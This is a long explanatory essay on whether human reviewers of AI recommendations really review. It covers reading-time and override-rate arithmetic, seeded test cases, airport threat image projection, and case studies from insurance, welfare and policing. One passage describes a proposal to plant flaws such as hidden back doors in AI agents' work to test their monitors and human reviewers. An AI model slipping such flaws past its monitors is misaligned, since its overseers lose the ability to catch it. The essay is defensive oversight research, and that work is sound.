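An approval log can expose the most obvious failures. If an officer approved 20 cases in the same second, she didn't examine them one by one. But the log is useful only if the version she approved is the one that took effect. *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* (Karl Hopkins, 2026) describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The uncorrected draft reached the court anyway, so his checking protected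 nobody, however good it was.

An inspector can learn more from how long the file was open. Suppose that the warehouse worker's file has 600 words. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, the file takes about two and a half minutes to read. If the officer had it open for four seconds, she would have had to read 9,000 words a minute to finish it, so she did not read the file.

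Three minutes would have been enough to read the attachment, but they don't prove that she did. She may have answered the phone, read the wrong attachment, or looked at the right one without concentrating. A short time doesn't prove negligence either. An officer who knows that the model misreads lump sums could go straight to the pay period on the payslip and settle the case in 15 seconds. A minimum of two and a half minutes would penalise that officer, and her colleagues would learn to leave files open to reach it.

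The total time a reviewer spends can show that she didn't read everything, but not which parts she missed. If the files averaged 1,000 words, reading 100 of them would take seven hours at the average reading speed Brysbaert reports, but the officers have six hours a day. An average reader would have to skim or skip some files every day, however conscientious she was.

Such calculations depend on what the timestamps mean. In January 2003, the Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed* reported that a member of the US Board of Immigration Appeals had signed more than 50 cases in one day, or nearly one every ten minutes over nine hours. The Justice Department objected that the date showed when the board mailed a case to the parties, not necessarily when a member decided it. In *Albathani v. INS* (2003), a challenge to the board's streamlined procedures, a federal appeals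 court noted that nobody could review the record of the asylum seeker's hearing in ten minutes. That would be a serious criticism of any member who took only ten minutes, but a mailing date doesn't show how long a member spent on a case.

Solomon Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a formula from search theory to connect time with detection. If a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find an error that is there, then a search of V minutes finds it with probability

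1 − e^(−V/κ).

If the back pay takes two minutes to find on average, an officer who searches for the full 3.6 minutes has an 83% chance of finding it, and one who searches for four seconds has a 3% chance. V counts minutes of searching, but the agency's clock records how long the file was open, so the inspector can use it only to set an upper limit on the officer's chance of finding the back pay.

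### Opened documents and eye movements

If the back pay appears only on the payslip, and the officer never opened the payslip, she can't have taken the back pay into account. An inspector could hardly get clearer evidence of this from a single case.

Lijo's experiment, which used AI reviewers rather than people, shows that a missing lookup can be informative. A model checked AI-written briefs against company filings, and Lijo logged every figure it looked up. When he told the model that 3% of the briefs contained an error, although 30% did, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When he told it the true rate, it looked something up in every review and let no wrong figure through. Across these two conditions and a third, the model let 16 errors through, all in reviews where it never looked up a line that would have exposed the error.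 It corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it did look up such a line.

People can be unreliable reviewers even when they have the evidence in front of them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of tests that would have exposed them. A log of their activity would presumably have made them look diligent.

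An eye tracker comes closer, since it can show whether the officer's gaze reached the line with the pay period. She can't have read the line if her gaze never reached it, but even if it did, she may have missed what the line said, like the 12 radiologists who looked straight at Trafton Drew's gorilla without reporting it. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, tested noticing in written material by asking physicians to interpret four radiology reports, one of which contained either an examination finding in the wrong place or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*. A physician who mentions the quotation has certainly read that line, but the test works only because the researchers knew beforehand what there was to notice.

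### Written reasons

A written reason can reveal that an officer misunderstood a case. If she wrongly writes that the warehouse worker's monthly wage has risen, she either didn't read the payslip or didn't understand it. If she writes that the payslip covers January to March, which appears nowhere else on the screen, whoever composed the sentence had information from the payslip. But the officer may have copied it from an AI, as the analysts in the coin-flip trial did with their reasons.

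The agency also requires a report for every override but nothing for an approval, so it has explanations only for the decisions in which an officer showed some independence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording reasons for agreement as well as disagreement and auditing a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping. An auditor could then look for reasons that would fit any file. If "Income exceeds the limit" appears under 60 of an officer's 100 approvals, the auditor knows which files to check, though the officer may just have had 60 simple cases. But writing 100 reasons a day would take up much of the time officers have for reading, and would encourage them to copy and paste.

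### What an override rate can mean

Agencies can count overrides cheaply, and the number looks like a measure of scrutiny. Suppose that the five officers overrode 12 of last month's 10,000 recommendations. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *s* the officers' catch rate, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that they reject by mistake. (The earlier inequality for total errors called the first two *w* and *c*.) A share *e* of the recommendations is wrong, and the officers reject a share *s* of those. The remaining share, 1 − *e*, is right, and they reject a share *f* of those. The override rate *o* is the sum:

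o = e·s + (1 − e)·f.

This is one equation with three unknowns, so very different months can produce the same 12 overrides:

| Error rate *e* | Catch rate *s* | Mistaken overrides *f* | Errors caught | Errors missed | Sound recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 80% | 0 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| 4% | 3% | 0 | 12 | 388 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.12% | 0 | 100 | 12 |

The agency could truthfully report an override rate of 0.12% in all three rows. In the first, the officers are careful and the model is excellent. In the second, the officers miss nearly all of the model's errors, and 388 people wrongly lose their payments. In the third, every override is a mistake.

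*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes that organisations separately count the errors reviewers correct, the errors they accept, and the correct outputs they change unnecessarily. As shares of all outputs, these are e·s, e·(1 − s) and (1 − e)·f. The paper adds a fourth outcome, in which a reviewer passes an ambiguous case to someone else to decide. The equation doesn't include this outcome, though an officer who passes on the right cases may be doing her job better than one who always decides.

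An override rate of zero can be evidence that a reviewer is not paying attention. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing". This inference is only reliable over enough cases. If the model is wrong once in 100 cases and an officer catches 80% of its errors, she has about a 45% chance of overriding nothing in a day of 100 files, but only about a one in ten million chance in a month of 2,000. An inspector should therefore worry about a month without overrides, but not a single day.

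A high override rate isn't reassuring by itself either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent corrections don't necessarily mean desirable oversight, and suggests combining the numbers with reviews of individual cases. An officer who overrode the AI on every twentieth file without reading it would record 100 overrides a month, far more than her colleagues, but on average only one of them would be right.

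### Finding the missing numbers

To estimate the catch rate, the agency can mix *seeded cases*, which are test cases with known correct answers, in with the real ones without telling the reviewer. When the recommendation in a seeded case is wrong, the agency knows that an approval is a missed error. Seeded cases with correct recommendations would likewise let it estimate *f*.

Suppose that an officer misses all 30 of her seeds. If her true catch rate were *s*, the chance of this would be (1 − s)^30, which falls to 5% when *s* is about 9.5%. The inspector can therefore be 95% confident that her catch rate is no higher than that. Lijo uses the same calculation for a run of drafts without errors. For *k* cases in a row, the upper limit is

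1 − 0.05^(1/k).

If she catches 27 of the 30, her estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 73% to 98%. Thirty seeds are enough to identify an officer who approves everything, but not to distinguish one who catches 75% of errors from one who catches 95%. Reviewing them would take her less than two hours a month.

Measuring the error rate requires a different method. The agency can have a second official decide a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation or the first officer's decision. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) checked a dataset of rule-based decisions this way. Three reviewers judged 400 randomly chosen items without seeing the models' judgments or one another's answers, and discussed their disagreements only afterwards.

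If the model's error rate were 4%, a sample of 200 recommendations should contain about eight errors. If the second official finds none, the same formula puts the error rate at no more than about 1.5%, which rules out the second row of the table. To confirm the first row, the agency would have to show that the error rate is no higher than 0.15%, which would take about 2,000 cases in a row without an error, a fifth of the month's work. The sample must also include overridden cases, because a sample of approvals alone estimates only the errors that got past the officers, which are e·(1 − s) of all recommendations. That figure is useful too, but a careful officer with a poor model and a careless officer with a good model can produce the same one.

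An agency that audits a smaller sample of automated decisions may need more human review overall. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated a fraud department that may automate decisions only where recent audits provide enough evidence that errors are rare. On one dataset, when the department audited 10% of the automated cases, people reviewed 23.2% of all transactions. When it audited only 5%, they reviewed 27.0%, because the department had too little evidence to automate as much.

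Re-review can miss errors that both reviewers make. A second official who doesn't recognise the abbreviation for back pay will agree with the first, and both will be wrong. Hopkins describes a case in which AI-generated court transcripts carried a real transcriber's name and signature. The opposing lawyers found 39 discrepancies by comparing them with an independent transcript. The official who phones the warehouse worker's employer is also checking against an independent source, and she may find errors that rereading would not reveal. But she learns only whether the decision was right, so if the first official approved 99 sound recommendations without reading them, all 99 will pass.

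Once the agency has all the numbers, it can check them against one another. Suppose the officers catch 80% of the seeded errors and re-review puts the model's error rate at 1%. Last month's 10,000 recommendations would then contain about 100 real errors, and the officers should have overridden at least 80 recommendations. They overrode 12, so they caught at most 12 of the real errors. The most likely explanation is that the seeded errors are easier to spot than the real ones.

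### Fake weapons in airport luggage

Airports have used seeded cases on a large scale. A *threat image projection* system adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows her whether it was fictional. If it was, she inspects the X-ray again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. The principle is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection.

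Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a fictional threat to 2.9% of bags. The researchers first asked how many tests an airport needs to tell good screeners from bad ones. They measured this by *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not luck. Reliability rises with the number of tests according to the Spearman–Brown formula: if a test has reliability r₁, one that is *k* times as long has reliability

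r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁).

In the first half-year, 93 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, and 357 gave 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. By the last half-year, the screeners' scores had become so similar that reaching 0.9 would have taken 728 tests per screener, more than any of them had completed. An agency that copied the airport's rate would give each officer 58 tests a month. If the first half-year's figures held for benefits files, the agency would need almost two months to get even a first indication of who was struggling.

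Screeners who scored higher on the fictional items were also better at finding real ones. The airport regularly sent people through security with real prohibited items, and Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 of these covert tests with the screeners' scores on the fictional items. A score one standard deviation higher went with almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But the screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the fictional ones, so the scores are better for comparing screeners, or one year with another, than for estimating how many real weapons get through.

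Part of the gap probably comes from flaws in the images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated images from an airport's system and judged that 34% contained visible flaws or unrealistic scenes. For example, a badly placed bomb can appear to pass through the heel of a shoe. A screener who learns to look for such flaws will score well without getting better at finding bombs. Scores at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the same images.

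Screeners have reasons to game the tests. European rules require extra training for those who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. At a benefits agency, one officer could undermine the test by telling her colleagues which recipient is fictitious. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* advises organisations to keep their test sets secret and rotate them.

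The tests also change the job they measure. Airports add fictional threats partly to make targets less rare, which should keep screeners looking. If the agency gave each officer 30 seeds a month on top of her 20 or so real errors, it would more than double the number of wrong recommendations she sees. This would probably make her more attentive, which is good, but her score would then be little evidence of how attentive she is in months without seeds.

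The feedback can also mislead people. Buser and colleagues note that a screener who has met threats only in these tests may assume a bag is harmless once the system confirms that it contains no fictional item, when she should worry that the item she saw is real. Covert tests help by reminding her of that possibility.

The airport's data also lacked usable false alarm rates, so Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate sensitivity (d′) or tell screeners who were good at spotting threats from those who flagged too many bags. Systems that show whole prepared images, some of them harmless, can measure both hit rates and false alarm rates.

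Used with care, the data can show more than who is struggling. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, cites a study in which such data showed that detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. But this depends on collecting the results, and in 2016 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that American airports had not sent all of theirs to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. The gaps made the data less useful for improving training.

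### Seeds for files, papers and AI agents

Office work has no obvious equivalent of the gun in the suitcase. The easiest test case for the agency to plant is a file with an altered income figure, but the model's real errors come from misinterpreting correct figures. *Counting the Bandages* shows how much the type of error matters. Lijo's AI reviewer caught 89% of the errors made by inserting another company's figure, which left the same figure in the draft twice. For the other types of error, it caught between 44% and 67%.

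Researchers who test AI systems as scientific reviewers have run into the same difficulty. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a researcher planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first attempt failed, and the researcher found that making good errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. For the agency, this could mean removing the second page of a payslip from a file. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) includes an unaltered copy of each paper so that it can count false alarms, but concedes that its planted errors may not match the mix that occurs naturally. The agency could avoid some of this difficulty by basing its planted errors on real ones found through appeals, with the names and dates changed, though it would still miss the kinds of error that nobody has ever appealed.

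A seed tests different parts of the system depending on where the agency plants it. A seed in the officers' queue tests the officers. If the agency planted one among the monthly records, modeled on the file of the woman whose hours had been cut, it would test whether the pipeline sends such a case to anyone.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research propose the second kind for companies whose AI agents now do much of their research and programming. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, throughout the agents' work and measure the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. They point out that American regulators already require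 comparable tests of airport screeners and clinical laboratories. Laboratories must process test samples alongside those of real patients, without being told the known results.

Apollo has tested some of the monitors this way, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them. Pistillo and colleagues also expect such tests to overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

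For major decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to release a model, they would have agents submit some deliberately flawed proposals and count how many the decision-makers override. This would expose a manager who approves every proposal. It would not detect option dependence, because that involves no flaw to catch. To detect that, the company would have to assign the agent's preferences at random, as the researchers did in the coin-flip trial.

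### Proof about one person's file

The warehouse worker wants to know whether anyone read his file. Suppose his officer reads 90% of her files, catches 95% of the errors in those, and approves the other 10% unread. She would catch 85.5% of errors overall, or about 26 of 30 seeded errors. The agency could reasonably be pleased with her, but his file might still be one she didn't read.

A reviewer's average score doesn't show whether she read a particular person's file. She may read nine files in ten, but out of 1,000 wrong recommendations, she approves 100 without reading the file and 45 after reading it. If the model was wrong about someone and she approved the recommendation anyway, the probability that she never read his file is 100 in 145, or 69%. The people who complain are mostly those whom the review failed, so a good average score is least informative about them.

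Conversely, an officer who missed all 30 seeds may still have read his file carefully, perhaps because she recognised his employer. Her result would be a strong reason to reopen all her cases, but it wouldn't prove what she did in his. Seeds, override rates and re-review provide evidence about rates across many cases. To judge a single file, the inspector has to go back to the traces that case left.

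In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology manager, proposes that organisations run *proof drills*. These are recurring exercises with a time limit, in which a team reconstructs one recent case from records that an outsider can check. He borrows the idea from cybersecurity, where organisations run exercises because a written plan doesn't show that anyone can carry it out. In his example, a firm has used AI to rank a customer's safety complaint as low priority. The firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but not the record that connects the complaint, the system's output, any human review and the final decision.

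For the warehouse worker, the team would have to assemble four things:

- **What happened:** the income data that came in, the model's recommendation, the officer's action and any changes she made, all with times.
- **The system in force:** which version of the model was running that day, with its instructions, main settings and the approval of any important changes.
- **What the result relied on:** the payslip and the other inputs that shaped the outcome, and where they came from.
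- **Who was responsible:** the named person in charge of the review, the checks that took place, and what the agency changed afterwards.

Bouzoukas suggests a 72-hour limit as a starting point for some workflows, adjusted for risk. He would treat a failed drill as a sign of weak controls that the organisation must repair and retest, not as proof of wrongdoing.

A drill can disprove a claim of oversight. It might show that the link to the payslip was broken that day, or that the payment system had already acted when the officer clicked. Neither her seed score nor the agency's override rate would have shown either problem in his case. But the team can find only what the pipeline recorded at the time. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) asks whether a hospital could show six months later what a clinician saw when overriding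 an AI recommendation, and whether intervention was possible at that moment. Royce Priem replies that these two facts exist only while the decision is being made, so nobody can reconstruct them later unless the system records them then.

Suppose the agency captured everything, and the drill shows that the payslip was on the officer's screen for three minutes, the override button worked, and she approved. This rules out most of the excuses the agency could make for the pipeline, but it doesn't show whether she read the payslip and misunderstood it or never took it in.

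A regulator could ask an agency to reconstruct 30 randomly chosen cases instead of one, so that the agency couldn't pick a case it had prepared. If the agency reconstructed all 30, the regulator could be 95% confident that it can reconstruct at least 90% of its cases. But an agency whose officers read nothing could still pass if it kept good records.

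## Human review in insurance, welfare and policing

Outsiders rarely get to plant test cases in a company or public agency. They know about the reviewers in the four systems below mainly from an insurer's internal spreadsheets, official statistics, interviews and, in one county, a software fault that accidentally created a test.

### Cigna's PxDx claims review

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, checks bills after treatment through a process called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"). Each bill carries one code for the test or procedure and another for the diagnosis. If Cigna's coverage policy accepts that diagnosis as a reason for that procedure, the software pays the claim. Otherwise, it marks the procedure as not medically necessary and passes the claim to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Many states require a doctor to review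 a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so the director is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense.

In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal company documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, that is enough time to read about five words. At 1.2 seconds each, all the denials together would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time, and the 121,000 that one director issued in January and February would have taken her about 40 hours. Former Cigna doctors said that directors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one recalled doing 50 in ten seconds.

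The unopened files may matter more than the 1.2 seconds, the best-known fact about PxDx. One denied claim was for a $350 blood test that Nick van Terheyden's doctor had ordered because persistent bone pain suggested a vitamin D deficiency, which the test confirmed. A director who spent ten minutes studying only the codes and the coverage policy would not have learned about the pain, and so would have lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

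Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to find a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

Cigna disputes this account in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*. It says that PxDx covers about 50 procedures, all fairly cheap, that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. It adds that patients have already been treated by the time a claim is denied, their doctor can resubmit the bill with another code, and a doctor in Cigna's network shouldn't charge them for a refused claim. These points suggest that the harm is smaller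 than the headlines implied, but they don't explain how directors reviewed the claims that the software refused to pay.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. If the rule is as mechanical as Cigna describes, a quick look at two codes might be enough to confirm that the software applied it correctly. But a trained clerk could do that, so it would not explain why the company needs a doctor. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted that it uses the process to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

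Six patients had brought the lawsuit, the first in July 2023. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits but let some of them pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage he had to take the patients' allegations as true, including the 1.2 seconds, so the ruling doesn't establish what the directors did.

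Three of the six patients could not pursue the surviving claims because PxDx had never reviewed their bills. Cigna presented evidence that it sends a separate letter after every PxDx denial and had sent none to these three, who had no evidence to the contrary. For the other three patients, a letter indicates that PxDx handled the bill but does not show whether a doctor read anything before signing the letter.

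By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked the court to give the patients until 29 October to argue that they should represent everyone with a PxDx denial. The trial date was 30 November 2027. The parties are sharing witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut, so sworn testimony from Cigna's staff may eventually show how the directors spent their time.

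### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

In 2014 Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch, the government hoped to cut costs, work more efficiently and tailor its help to individuals. According to Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed*, the software scored 24 pieces of data about each person, giving each piece between 0 and 8 points. Some of the data, such as age, gender and disability, came from the registration form, but most came from an interview by a clerk at a computer. The total score determined the person's profile, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for.

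The system placed 2% of unemployed people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, it classified people in profile III as lacking "employment potential" and formally excluded them from most programmes for getting people back to work.

Officially, the software only gave advice and clerks made the final decision, but they changed well under 1% of the assigned profiles. An override rate that low could mean that the scores were nearly always right or that nobody checked them. Niklas reports that many clerks treated the computer's decision as final, while others treated the score as one part of a broader assessment. A third group adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected.

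A clerk in the third group may never have needed an override, because her choice of answers could affect the profile. The interview asked, for example, what mainly kept the person from returning to work, and the software accepted only 22 fixed answers. Suppose a man said that he looked after his sick mother and that the last bus left before the late shift ended. The clerk could have entered either obstacle, and if the two carried different points, her choice might have determined which profile the software gave him. The record would still have shown that she left the profile unchanged. The official figure may therefore understate clerks' influence, and it can't show whether they used it well.

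Unemployed people could not easily notice an error because the scoring rules were confidential until a court case forced their publication. The regulations also made it difficult to change a profile. Niklas reports that the ministry in charge eventually acknowledged some problems and announced changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019, after criticism from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog.

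Researchers are still studying why the clerks intervened so rarely. *How context matters* (2025) argues that earlier work on such oversight focused on people's cognitive limitations. Its study of the Polish job centres identifies four kinds of influence on the clerks: policy, the organisation, their professional background and the technology. On this account, a clerk who understood automation bias might still have approved every profile because her job centre's rules gave her little reason not to.

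### Spain's VioGén

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer another attack. An officer interviews her and fills in a questionnaire. For most of the system's history, the software then returned one of five levels, from "not appreciable" to "extreme", and the level determined how much protection the police offered. The officer could raise the level but not lower it.

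The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the software's rating in about 95% of cases. Because officers could only raise a rating, the other 5% or so includes only ratings they thought were too low. Suppose an officer thinks that four ratings in 100 are too low and ten are too high. She can change only the four, so her override rate is 4% although she disagrees with 14% of the ratings. The rule makes sense as a precaution, since a rating that is too low can lead to a woman's death. But it means that the override rate can't be compared directly with the Polish one.

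The officers also supplied most of the information the software used for its rating. As in Poland, an officer who thought a woman was in serious danger could reflect this in the answers, and the software might then produce a high rating that needed no correction.

In 2024 the *New York Times* reported on Lobna Hemid, who told police in 2022 that her husband had beaten her. The VioGén software rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. The newspaper also reported that in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the victims as at negligible or low risk.

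These deaths show that a low rating could be disastrously wrong, but not how often officers could have known it was. Most women in the system had low ratings, so some killings would have occurred in that group even if the software had ranked the risks fairly well. To judge the officers, an auditor would need to know what each officer heard in the interview, and whether officers raised the rating more often for women who were later attacked than for women with the same initial rating who were not.

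The Interior Ministry has defended VioGén as a tool that helps police protect more women and lets officers raise a rating when they see reason to. In 2025 it introduced VioGén 2, which no longer has the "not appreciable" risk level. The lowest rating a woman who reports violence can now receive is "low", and officers still have to notice when that rating is wrong.

### Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline

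Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has scored these reports from 1 to 20, using public records about the family rather than what the caller says. A higher score means a higher estimated risk, such as the risk that the county will later remove the child from the home.

A call screener listens to the allegation, looks up the family's history, sees the score and recommends whether the county should investigate. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to.

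For a time, a software fault gave the tool wrong data about some families, so the screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the scores the tool should have shown. They could then compare the screeners' decision on each report with both the score the screeners saw and the one they should have seen.

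"A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop" (2020) found that child welfare hotline screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow an algorithm's risk score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

Suppose the tool displayed a score of 16 for 200 reports. The score was correct for 100 of them, but should have been 8 for the other 100. A screener who looks only at the score can't tell the two groups apart, so she recommends investigating the same share of each, say 70%. If she instead recommends investigating 70 reports in the first group and 45 in the second, something other than the displayed score must have influenced her, perhaps evidence such as the caller's account or the family's file.

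An override rate can't reveal this. A screener who overrode every twentieth score without looking at the report would have done so equally often in both groups, so her inattention would have shown up in the comparison. So would the bias of a screener who routinely disregarded high scores because she distrusted computers. The fault had another advantage over seeded cases, since the reports were real and the screeners didn't know that anyone would use them as a test.

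The corrected score is only the tool's own estimate from the right data, so a screener who departed from it may have been right about the child. The researchers also didn't assign the errors at random. The fault affected particular kinds of data, so families with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that also influenced the screeners. And a screener could have responded this way without noticing that a score was wrong. She may have formed her view from the phone call and given the score limited weight, which is attention to the evidence but not quite the same as catching an error.

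Later research supports the view that the screeners used their own judgment. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) examined four years of the hotline's decisions. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points, and it would have been 20 if the county had followed the tool alone. Screeners who copied the score could not have produced the smaller gap, though it doesn't establish that their decisions were more accurate.

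When the Associated Press reported on these disparities in 2022, county officials called the research hypothetical and said that workers could always override the tool. In early 2023 the AP reported that the US Justice Department was looking into whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. The county's defence relied heavily on its screeners. Unlike the other three operators, the county had published evidence that its screeners did more than follow the score.

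### Time, information and the cost of disagreeing

The four jobs differ in more than how long they take:

| System | Time with the case | Information besides the output | Cost of disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PxDx | 1.2 seconds on average, which Cigna disputes | Codes, coverage policy and basic claim data | Handling a claim separately instead of in a batch, while a monthly scorecard counts cases |
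| Polish profiling | An interview at a computer | The person's own account | Extra time, and possible trouble with a supervisor |
| VioGén | An interview and a questionnaire | The woman's account and other police evidence | Responsibility for a higher level of protection; lowering the rating is impossible |
| Allegheny | A phone call and a search of records | The caller's allegation and the family's file | A supervisor's approval to leave the highest-scoring reports uninvestigated |

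Lack of time can't be the whole explanation. The Polish clerks and Spanish officers met the person concerned and spent far longer on each case than Cigna's directors, yet they rarely changed the result.

A more promising explanation is that reviewers depart from a score when they know something it leaves out. The clerks and officers entered what they had heard into the software, so they could reasonably assume that the score already reflected it. The Allegheny screeners knew something that the score left out, which gave them a reason to depart from it. PxDx left out the patient's medical record, but the directors didn't have it either. This explanation is a hypothesis. Nobody has found a fault like Allegheny's in the Polish or Spanish software, and one might have revealed more attention there than the override rates suggest.

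Reviewers who notice a problem still have to be willing to act on it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group that studied the profiling, reported that clerks gave three reasons for leaving profiles unchanged: they lacked time to think about them, feared repercussions from their supervisors, and believed the process was objective. Only the last is automation bias. A clerk who lacked time or feared repercussions might have known a profile was wrong and let it stand.

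*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes in unusual detail what can happen to a reviewer who disagrees, this time in another part of Cigna. Debby Day was a medical director at the company for more than 15 years. In this account she worked with nurses' recommendations rather than PxDx, and many of them were about whether to approve payment for a treatment before the patient received it. A director who agreed with a denial could paste in the wording the nurse had prepared. Day and another former director said colleagues called this "click and close".

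Day checked the files, and she found serious mistakes. One nurse had recommended refusing a neck scan as unnecessary when the injury was to the patient's hip. Another had entered a mother's name in place of her newborn's in a request for an epilepsy evaluation, which would have led to a denial. But Day also cleared fewer cases than most of her colleagues. Cigna tracked this on a monthly dashboard that it shared with more than 70 doctors. The reporters found that they could reproduce 87% of the doctors' scores with a simple formula:

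score = (cases handled × minutes allotted per case) ÷ minutes worked.

Doctors who handled several kinds of case were scored on the total minutes allotted to those cases. Requests for advance approval were allotted four minutes each, close to the 3.6 minutes at the benefits agency. A director would need to clear 120 such requests in an eight-hour day to score 100%. If she spent 40 minutes on one doubtful file, she would have time for only 110 others and would score 92.5%, even if she found that the injury in that file was to the hip.

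In October 2020 Cigna put Day on a plan that required her to reach a score of at least 70%, slightly below the median, and warned that it might dismiss her if she failed. For cases allotted four minutes, that meant averaging no more than 5.7 minutes each. One of her managers had written that the volume of cases was a factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Day refused to change how she reviewed, took a long leave for depression and retired in 2022.

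Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee and said it doesn't allow directors to rubber-stamp nurses' recommendations. It said directors' pay didn't depend on denials or speed, and that it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing. It also called the reporters' copy of the dashboard inaccurate, without specifying the errors. Day's account is only one person's, but emails, a recorded call and two other former directors support parts of it.

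Cigna also argued that pressure to work fast could not favour denials, because refusing a request takes longer than approving it and may require a closer look at the clinical data, a letter and perhaps a call to the patient's doctor. Another former director said refusing was far quicker, because the nurse had already written the reasons. Both could be right, depending on how much the nurse had done. A director in a hurry will tend to choose whichever answer somebody has already prepared. Similarly, participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues accepted more wrong figures when rejecting one meant typing a correction.

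Disagreeing was also harder for the Allegheny screeners, who needed a supervisor's approval to set aside the highest scores. But asking for approval lets a second person judge the reasons for disagreeing and share the responsibility, whereas Day's score counted only minutes. She and others asked their managers how often appeals overturned the directors' decisions, which would have given some indication of whether slower reviews were better, but she said nobody would tell them.

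## Human approval of AI-assisted military targets

Armed forces that use AI to find targets usually cite, as a safeguard, the officers who must approve those targets. Such checks have to work before a strike, because nobody can appeal against it afterwards. Nick van Terheyden, by contrast, could appeal when Cigna refused to pay for his blood test, and an outside reviewer eventually read his records.

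### From a database entry to a strike

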